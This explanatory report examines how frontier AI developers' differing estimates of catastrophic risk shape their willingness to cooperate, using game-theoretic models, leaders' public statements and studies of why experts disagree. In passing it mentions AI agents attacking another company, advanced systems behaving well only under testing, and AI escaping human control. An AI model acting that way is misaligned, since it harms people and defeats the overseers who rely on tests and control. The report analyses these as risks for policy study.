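# Disagreement about catastrophic risk among AI developers and its effect on cooperation

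## What is the disagreement, and why would it matter for cooperation?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. Several of their leaders have warned publicly that their technology could cause a disaster, but they differ widely on how likely that is.

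The disagreement matters because a company that holds back a model for further tests may fall behind a rival that does not. Each company therefore has a reason to slow down only if the others do too. Whether they can agree to do so depends partly on whether each thinks the danger is serious. Researchers usually study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one influential line of models, all the players have the same view of the danger.

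### What the leaders fear, and what they could agree to do

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the dangers of AI as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. "Catastrophic risk" covers dangers of this kind that could reach the scale of a civilisation, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control or an engineered pandemic. A catastrophic risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes a disaster of that size. Two estimates are comparable only if they use the same definition, time span and conditions.

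Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, anyone who offers a single probability of disaster is also forecasting how careful developers and governments will be, which is easy to overlook.

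In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that companies cooperate when they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defect when they let it fall below that level. They call development responsible if most people would find the remaining risks tolerable and the evidence for that judgement is good enough. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on price and products.

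By late 2026 the proposals had become fairly concrete. One group concerns shared safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) offers a starting point for these standards. It also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), OpenAI wants laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

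Amodei also asks every frontier developer to take in embedded evaluators, independent examiners with access much like an employee's who can inspect both training and finished models and publish what they find. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he wants governments to grant limited antitrust exemptions so that rivals can legally discuss safety, and that he wants coordination with China. SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have already accepted a milder form of outside review. In a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that year, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

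Another measure is to slow development itself. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successor, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. An auditor costs a company money but barely slows it down, while a three-month wait could make it lose the lead. A leader who thinks the danger is small can therefore sign the accord without much thought and still oppose the delay.

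Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report for the Associated Press that the leading firms could in theory slow their progress at any time. Competition keeps each of them from slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing everyone down together.

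### Three games

Suppose two firms each choose whether to restrain, which means holding back development until someone has judged it safe, or to build, which means pressing ahead. What they do depends on how each firm ranks the four possible outcomes, and three rankings matter here. The table shows these rankings from one firm's point of view, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
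|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| It builds, its rival restrains | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains, its rival builds | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both build | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by building, whatever the other does. Building wins the market if the rival holds back, and avoids coming second if the rival builds too. So both build, although both would prefer that neither did. A promise does not help much, because each firm has a reason to break it. The firms need an outside authority that can punish a breach, or some other change in the incentives to build.

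In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, the order of the two best outcomes is reversed, so each firm would rather hold back than build if its rival holds back too. Mutual restraint is then stable because neither firm gains by leaving it, but mutual building is also stable because neither wants to be the only one to stop. The obstacle to restraint is each firm's doubt that the other will hold back, and good monitoring may be enough to remove that doubt.

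Of the three, Deadlock offers the least hope of a pact. A firm with these preferences would rather both sides build than both hold back. It has no reason to sign even a perfectly enforced treaty, because the treaty would leave it worse off in its own view.

A firm's column depends partly on how likely its leader thinks a catastrophe is. A leader who thinks it very unlikely will find building alone attractive. Building alone becomes less attractive as the estimate rises, because a catastrophe would also hit the firm that caused it, and at some point mutual restraint looks better. Two leaders with different estimates can therefore be in different columns even though they face the same technology and market. One thinks the two firms need only reassure each other, while the other sees a temptation to build or sees nothing to negotiate about.

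### Who assumes that everyone sees the same danger?

The best-known formal model does not allow for that situation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a team that wins with safety 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

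A successful project is worth 1 to the team that completes it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. How much a team values a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have enmity 1, capability ranges from 0 to 1 like safety, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Winning is worth the team's safety level, which is the chance that the victory goes well, and losing is worth nothing. But the cut also adds one point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when safety is one half, so both teams choose that level and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the teams can see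 each other's capability, the average risk rises to about 67 per cent. If the teams don't know either capability but enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

This happens even though every team understands the danger perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues assume "a definite probability" of disaster that depends only on the winner's precautions, and they give all teams the same payoffs and the same enmity. The teams differ only in capability, and capability is the only thing they may be uncertain about. The model doesn't allow for one team to believe that a safety level of one half leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster while its rival believes the chance is 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could add different enmities or uncertainty about outcomes, but they leave both out.

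Later work kept the assumption. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profits. They note that its payoffs imply a disaster that affects all firms equally, which is a reasonable simplification if the disaster is human extinction. But the model also assumes that all firms agree on how probable the disaster is, which does not follow from its affecting them equally.

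Readers sometimes place Askell and colleagues in the same tradition, but their framework is looser. They write down a separate set of payoffs for each company and state that expected values are "relative to the agent's beliefs". Two firms with different fears fit into it without any change. They then name five things that make a firm more willing to cooperate:

- confidence that the other firm will cooperate too;
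- a high value placed on mutual cooperation;
- little to lose if the other firm fails to reciprocate;
- little to gain from exploiting the other firm's restraint;
- a low value placed on the outcome in which nobody cooperates.

Askell and colleagues describe how a difference in perceived risk can undermine cooperation in several ways at once. A less cautious company is more tempted to stop cooperating because it sees less harm in doing so. A cautious company can foresee this and trusts its rival less. It also expects more damage if the incautious company gets ahead, which makes holding back alone look even worse. One company's lack of worry can therefore lead a worried one to build AI.

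The paper makes that argument in a single sentence, without numbers. The remedy it suggests is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that firms can safely ignore safety and security risks. This works where somebody can show which belief is mistaken, as an auditor can for bias in a deployed credit-scoring system. When the disagreement is about systems that nobody has built yet, each side will tend to think the other needs correcting.

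Askell and colleagues also reserve the term "collective action problem" for cases in which every firm prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, which excludes cases where a firm is in deadlock. They allow that a bargain may still be possible if cooperation creates more value in total, because the firm that wants the pact could compensate the one that does not. It is unclear whether any frontier developer would pay a competitor to slow down.

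### Four beliefs behind one number

A leader's overall estimate of the risk is only one of the beliefs that shape the choice between holding back and building. It is the one interviewers ask about, and it most directly determines whether the leader sees winning as desirable or dangerous. As early as 2019, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts wrote in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that teams can hold different and biased beliefs about the level and nature of the risk, and can also differ in how much risk they will accept.

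Leaders may also disagree about whose AI would be dangerous. Imagine one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent if her own firm wins the race and at 30 per cent if her rival's does. Her rival believes the reverse. If both think they are equally likely to win, each will report the same overall risk, 17.5 per cent, and they will appear to agree in a survey. Yet each has a strong reason to win. Such beliefs can also affect whether firms cooperate. In its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. The promise has force only if OpenAI's leaders are able to see a competitor as value-aligned and safety-conscious.

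Developers may also disagree about how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Suppose two leaders both put the risk at 20 per cent, but one expects a year's delay to cut it to 10 per cent and the other expects a cut to 19. Only the first has much reason to give up a year of revenue. Amodei says a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies spend the time on alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), testing and better operations.

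Others doubt that a modest delay achieves much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that development must halt. He compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, which has to stop because braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 is no use. He is just as scathing about Anthropic's own first step, a 14-day wait before it applies a new frontier model to research on more capable ones. But the belief that short delays add little safety does not by itself favour either side. Someone who shares it but thinks a halt is impossible could conclude that there is no point in slowing down at all.

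Finally, developers may disagree about timing. Han and colleagues observe that teams may expect powerful general AI at different dates, and that a team that thinks it is far off may misjudge the risk of a rival's unsafe system. A leader who expects the danger in fifteen years can agree with a colleague about its size and still see no reason to hold back this year's model. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* thought the matter urgent because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun human understanding. Anyone who doubts that premise can accept the rest of the statement without seeing a need to act now.

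### Facts, values and the sources of a gap

All four of these beliefs are about facts, namely what will happen and what would happen if people acted differently. Leaders can also disagree about values, meaning how good or bad the outcomes would be. For example, two leaders might agree that building carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of success, and both count success as worth 1. If the first thinks a catastrophe would be 5 times as bad as success is good, that leader expects a net gain of 0.4 (0.9 minus 0.5). If the second thinks it would be 20 times as bad, that leader expects a net loss of 1.1 (0.9 minus 2). More safety evidence could leave them just as far apart, because they already agree on the probabilities.

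Delay also has victims, and people weigh them differently. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. Someone who gives great weight to such deaths may accept more risk than others do, even if they agree on how large the risk is. Enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues also reflects values, since it measures how much a team minds losing. Outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's actions whether it differs from others in its values or in its estimate of the risk. A firm that builds quickly may have a leader who thinks the danger is slight, or one who thinks it is grave but would hate to see a rival win.

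Even a purely factual disagreement can have two sources. One is private information, which one side has and the other lacks. Anthropic found and repaired more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. Before Anthropic disclosed this, a competitor could only guess at the state of its defences, so the two companies might reasonably have formed very different estimates of the chance that someone would steal a dangerous model from Anthropic.

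The other source of disagreement is different priors, the beliefs people hold before seeing a given piece of evidence. People with different priors can study the same evidence and still disagree. Amodei holds that, with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. Priors may not explain all of this disagreement, because Amodei sees internal results that Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, does not. But the dispute is mostly about whether methods that work on present models will work on far more capable ones, and no company has internal results that settle that question.

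When firms disagree because they hold different private information, they can narrow the gap by opening their records or letting in an evaluator both sides trust. When they disagree because they have different priors, the same disclosure may achieve little. The well-known theorems on how rational people come to agree assume common priors, so they do not apply here in their basic form. For example, if a model passes a hard safety test, a leader who expected safety methods to keep working will be reassured, but one who expects advanced systems to learn to behave well under testing may not be reassured at all.

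## How far apart are the companies' leaders, and why?

There is little public record of what these leaders believe about catastrophic risk. Amodei and Musk have estimated the probability of a catastrophe, Altman and Hassabis have mostly described the danger in words, and hardly anyone has said when it might happen. Their statements still matter because rivals and governments have little else to help them predict how a company will behave.

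### What the leaders had said by July 2026

Amodei's best-known figure comes from a public conversation in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked him for his "p(doom)", a slang term that Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered a looser question. He gave 25 per cent to things going "really, really badly" and 75 per cent to their going "really, really well". These figures leave no room for anything in between, so he was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than estimating the chance of extinction.

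An earlier estimate of his was better defined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In a January 2026 essay, he warned of a "real danger" of such damage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he meant the danger if nobody intervenes quickly and sensibly.

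Musk's number is harder to trace, because Axios reports that he has gone as high as 20 per cent but gives neither the occasion nor his definition of doom. When his company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well. In April 2026 he told a jury that AI could kill everyone, as Roytburg (2026) reported for Fortune. He was testifying in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. A person who puts the risk at 20 per cent could consistently make both remarks.

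In a July 2025 interview, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, refused to give a number for the risk (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said a number would imply a precision that nobody has, because nobody knows how quickly the technology will advance or how controllable it will be. He still called for perhaps ten times more research on the risks. In May 2026 he told Axios that he was discussing possible safety measures with the heads of other laboratories (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

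Altman has described how bad the worst case would be without saying how likely it is. Fortune (2023) quotes his remarks at an investors' event in San Francisco. His starkest sentence comes from a 2015 essay, quoted in a Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE. The table lists these statements with one from Sundar Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company.

| Leader | Date | Wording | Probability | Source |
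|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Before September 2025 | "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10 to 25% | Scher and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | 17 September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | "real danger" of damage to civilisation, without good intervention | None given | Axios |
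| Elon Musk (SpaceXAI) | Before September 2025 | "p(doom)", not defined | Up to 20% | Axios |
| Elon Musk | July 2025 | "Most likely it'll be good" | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | 28 April 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | None given | Roytburg |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | None given | TimesLIVE |
| Sam Altman | 12 January 2023 | "the worst case is lights-out for all of us" | None given | Fortune |
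| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | July 2025 | "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" | Refused | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | None given | Axios |

The two leaders who estimated the risk gave similar numbers. They differ more from people who have given no estimate or who think the subject is overblown. In September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that each laboratory already has enough reason to act safely on its own, while Eric Xu of the Chinese company Huawei suggested that Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to perceive the risks that American ones report. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips and does not compete with its customers at the frontier, said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be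 the end of the world. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft was much more worried and said that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is an immense challenge.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What do AI company leaders think about extinction risk?*, an undated web page, lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as signatories of a statement in these terms. But someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50 per cent, just as governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without agreeing on how likely they are.

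### Are the leaders more worried than other researchers?

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people from the leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues report that 38 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that the result of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". If Amodei and Musk mean roughly the same thing by a bad outcome, both are more worried than most of the researchers surveyed.

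Famous researchers tend to be worried too. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, spoke in 2023 of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argue for an international halt, so they had a motive to collect alarming quotations. The survey is better evidence of what researchers in the field think, although it is three years old and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

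Much less is known about the staff of the frontier developers. According to the web page just mentioned, "AI engineers" put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent on average, but the page names no survey, and an AI engineer may not work at a frontier developer. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do work at one, but a petition counts only people who agree with its text. It leaves out everyone who was never asked, was afraid to sign, or thought the text went too far or not far enough.

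### Why the numbers are hard to compare

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios calls it a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with engineered viruses to machines that escape control, and lists Hinton's figure for extinction next to Amodei's 25 per cent for things going very badly. Amodei's figure may be higher only because it includes bad outcomes other than extinction. If he thinks two in five of the very bad futures end in extinction, his estimate for extinction would be 10 per cent, at the bottom of Hinton's range.

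The meaning of a leader's estimate depends on the question asked. Fridman asked Hassabis for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which would include a nuclear war in which AI played no part, but Hassabis replied about AI. He also said he would be really worried for humanity if something like AI were not on its way, given problems such as climate change and ageing. For him the relevant comparison is between a future with AI and one without it, and a single p(doom) describes only one of them.

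None of the statements in the table specifies a time period, and the same person could give very different numbers for different periods without changing his mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was unusually precise when he said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within the next decade was over 10 per cent. If the risk were exactly 10 per cent in every decade, the chance of surviving five decades would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, so the risk over fifty years would be 41 per cent.

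Leaders' estimates of the risk by a given date also depend on when they expect powerful AI to arrive. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports Hassabis saying that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or outdo people across the board, was five to ten years away and probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Musk testified in spring 2026 that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. If both thought such a system had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it appeared, Musk would put the risk before 2030 at about 20 per cent and Hassabis would put it close to zero. On these assumptions, Hassabis's answer would be almost the same as Huang's 0 per cent for 2030.

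Estimates of risk also depend on what they assume. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that AI outperforms humans at every task. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent on that assumption, but sees only an even chance of such AI this century, has an unconditional estimate of 5 per cent for the risk from such AI. Other assumptions are unstated. Pichai said in 2025 that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios and that the underlying risk was high. Those statements are consistent if "underlying" means the risk before anyone acts to reduce it.

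Much of this would be easy to fix. An interviewer could ask every leader for the probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2040, first if development continues as it is now and then if all the leading companies slow down by a year. The difference between the two answers would be more useful than either answer alone, because it would show how much the leader thinks a pact to slow down would reduce the risk.

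### Do they believe what they say?

A leader's estimate of the risk is also a public statement by the head of a company. Talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, which may please investors, and it can attract researchers who want to work on safety. It can also lead to rules that a rich company can afford to follow but a newcomer cannot. Playing down the danger reassures customers and gives governments less reason to interfere. Because leaders have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk, outsiders have no standard way to correct their estimates.

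When Hubinger gave his estimate, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, Axios found that many people took it for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. The quarrel about motives had already become personal a year earlier, when Amodei complained of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

Statements that leaders made before they had anything to sell are better evidence of what they believe. In a 2015 essay, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. OpenAI began that year as a nonprofit without a product. He might have changed his mind since.

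Leaders' actions are another guide to their views, but an ambiguous one. In 2023, Musk both backed a call for a six-month halt to AI development and launched his own AI company, xAI. He may never have taken the danger seriously, or he may have taken it seriously but thought that others would build the technology with or without him. Scher and colleagues report that he has given the second explanation.

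Musk repeated some of these claims under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, testifying that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI. Witnesses can be punished for lying, but describing AI as dangerous could help his case, which was that OpenAI had abandoned a mission to protect humanity. The lawyers also couldn't test any probability estimates. The Mendocino Voice reports that the judge barred Musk's expert witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, from giving his opinion on the likelihood of extinction. When Musk's lawyer argued that she had only ruled out numbers, she forbade Russell to discuss a catastrophic event at all.

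Economists often measure beliefs through bets, but this works badly here because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Even a sincere number may not be an estimate in the usual sense. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10 per cent inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If someone uses the number that way, a move from 10 to 15 per cent is weak evidence that their view has changed.

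### Where do the arguments part?

The reasons people give are more informative than their numbers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The guests include Altman and other heads of companies, as well as researchers and critics.

First, two language models, one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarised each guest's views and broke every argument down into a conclusion and its premises. A model from OpenAI then compared their versions with the source and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added premises that a speaker had left unspoken but that the argument needed.

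Koçak and colleagues next paired each optimistic argument about existential risk (the risk of extinction or something comparable) with each pessimistic argument by a different speaker. In 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then looked for the claims that clashed in these pairs. Koçak and colleagues call a clash a root if it would remain after the two speakers had settled their other differences.

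The average shares for these pairs show that the roots are distributed differently from the premises. The two distributions would match if people were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise. Definitions make up the small remainder in each column.

| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
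| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are therefore about cause and effect and about predictions. One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can never guarantee control of superintelligence. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, and expects good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent control would need software without a single error for a century or more, and that humanity gets no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for defences to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

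Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can foresee and control what it does, while pessimists see a process that produces abilities and failures nobody planned. Amodei talks as if he is on the emergence side. "We grow them more than we build them," he said of AI systems at the Council on Foreign Relations. Hassabis says nobody knows how fast AI will progress, which is a forecasting question, or how controllable the systems will be, which is a causal one.

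The study has weaknesses. The podcast guests were not drawn from any defined population, and what they say in a friendly interview may differ from what they think, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The human check they describe covers the extraction of the arguments but not how well the models sorted the disagreements into causes and values, a step the table depends on. Two doctoral students did the check in two rounds, using the same thirty summaries. In the first, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and in the second they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. Still, a separate project in which opposing experts argued with one another for months came to a similar diagnosis.

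A more serious limit is the subject of the guests' arguments. Most people think extinction is bad, so values have little bearing on an argument about whether AI threatens it. A company, however, has to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Values matter more when the podcast's subject is closer to such a decision. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their root disagreements are about causes, such as whether the losses will correct themselves, and two are about values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms. An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement on moral values over existential risk. The later figure of one root disagreement in nine seems a safer summary, and even that may be too low for disagreements about what to do.

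At least one reported dispute between the leaders was over values. Musk says he decided to start OpenAI after an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk gave this account in a trial where it helped his case. If it is accurate, no safety test could have resolved their disagreement.

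### Who starts an AI company?

Leaders of AI companies chose to build the technology, and that choice is related to what they believe, so they are not a random selection of informed people. In his 2004 paper *Rational Overoptimism*, the economist Eric Van den Steen explained how this can produce optimism without any faulty reasoning. People start with different priors and pick the course of action that looks best to them, so on average they overrate the one they pick.

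Suppose an entrepreneur is considering four ventures, each with a true chance of success of 50 per cent. She estimates their chances at 35, 45, 55 and 65 per cent. Her estimates are right on average, so she is not too optimistic in general. But she will choose the fourth venture, and she overestimates its chances by 15 percentage points. If she had more ventures to choose from, her estimate for the one she chose would probably be further off. The same happens at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

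Applied crudely to AI, this predicts that the founders of AI companies think the technology is safer than others do. But Amodei and Musk give higher estimates of catastrophic risk than most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The comparison is weak, because leaders who see little danger have less reason to offer an estimate. Still, it suggests that something other than a belief in low overall risk leads people to found these companies.

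The companies' histories suggest a different kind of selection, in which people who were frightened of AI founded companies because they thought it would be in better hands if they took part. Musk testified that he wanted OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google, which had nearly all the money, computers and talent. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's future founders had come to feel that such an important technology had to be built well.

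Van den Steen's logic applies to that second belief. Suppose a founder thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if she stays out and 25 per cent if she joins in. She will start her company despite being very pessimistic about AI, and she has probably overestimated the five-point difference she makes. An equally pessimistic person who thinks he would make no difference becomes a professor or a critic instead. This selection fills the industry with people who see a large danger and trust themselves to handle it better than their competitors.

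Some leaders say they can make AI safe if their own company builds it. "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," Musk said during the trial, according to The Decoder. In the same trial, Musk and Altman each claimed to want safe AI for everyone's benefit and accused the other of wanting to control it. Rival founders cannot all be right that their own company is the safest, which is some evidence that at least a few of them are overconfident, but it does not show how they became so.

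An alternative explanation to selection is motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what suits them. A founder may start with an open mind, then find the arguments that AI is safe more convincing once he owns a large part of a company that depends on them. Selection happens before the company exists and motivated reasoning afterwards, so telling them apart would require following the same people over time. If their estimates of the risk fell after they acquired shares, with no good news about safety to explain it, that would suggest motivated reasoning.

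The little evidence available on AI leaders does not show such a fall. Altman described the worst case about as bleakly in 2023, when OpenAI had become a serious business, as he had in 2015. Musk still told a jury in 2026 that AI could kill everyone, and the judge remarked that he was building a company in the same field "despite these risks". In July 2025 Musk had said he was somewhat reconciled to a bad outcome because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". If ownership affected him at all, it may have changed how much he minds the risk more than how large he thinks it is. But these are a few remarks by two men, and neither has published a series of estimates that anyone could check.

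It would be useful to know which process is at work, because a founder who learns about the selection effect can allow for it, as an experienced bidder lowers her bid. She can also give more weight to an outside examiner's findings, which a founder with a motive to feel safe may discount. In both cases, the leaders will probably disagree most about their own companies, each thinking the other companies more dangerous than those companies' leaders do.

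## What happens when two rival firms disagree about the risk?

A game with two firms is enough to show how disagreement about risk affects their choices. Each firm can restrain itself or build, and each has its own estimate, p, of the probability that building leads to catastrophe. The firms are otherwise identical, so any difference in their behavior must come from their beliefs.

### The payoffs

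If both firms show restraint, nobody builds the new system, so each firm's payoff is 0. The other payoffs measure how much better or worse a firm expects to do than that.

A firm that builds alone is sure to win the race. It gains W if all goes well, which has probability 1 − p, and loses D if there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pD. A firm that holds back while its rival builds is sure to lose the race. It loses L if the rival's system works as intended and D if it doesn't. If both firms build, each has an even chance of winning, so each firm's expected payoff when all goes well is (W − L)/2.

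| Outcome | The firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 |
| It builds, its rival restrains | (1 − p)W − pD |
| It restrains, its rival builds | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| Both build | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

The last three rows contain the same term for catastrophe, −pD, because in this model only the winner's system is dangerous, so a second builder adds no risk. A firm whose rival is building therefore cannot make the world safer by staying out. Joining the race raises its payoff by (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive whenever p is below 1. Under that condition, the best reply to a rival that builds is to build, however high the firm's estimate of the risk.

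A firm's beliefs about risk affect its choice only when its rival restrains. The firm then gets 0 if it restrains too and (1 − p)W − pD if it builds. These payoffs are equal at the threshold probability, p = W/(W + D). A firm with a higher estimate prefers to restrain as long as its rival does, so it is in an assurance game. A firm with a lower estimate prefers to build whatever its rival does, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock.

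L does not appear in the threshold because a firm cannot lose a race if its rival restrains. The fear of coming second can make a firm more eager to build if its rival builds, but it cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

### How likely must a catastrophe be?

In an August 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher uses this threshold to challenge the common view that both sides of the AI race would like to stop but neither can risk stopping alone. The post replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50 per cent only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ratios of that size are easy to defend when the catastrophe could be human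 extinction.

The post also quotes an objection that is harder to answer, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in 2024 that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military supremacy is at stake. In the game, whatever persuades a leader to raise p may also persuade her to raise W. If D stays at 9 while W rises from 1 to 3, the threshold goes up from 10 to 25 per cent. A reader of the post suggested that somebody could even value winning more than avoiding a catastrophe, for instance because he expects AI to save him from dying of old age. His threshold would then be above 50 per cent.

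Other writers had already questioned the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI races. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game), because the assumptions that make the prize look decisive also make the race extremely dangerous. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, warned that the winner of such a race may be the AI itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, added that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish person.

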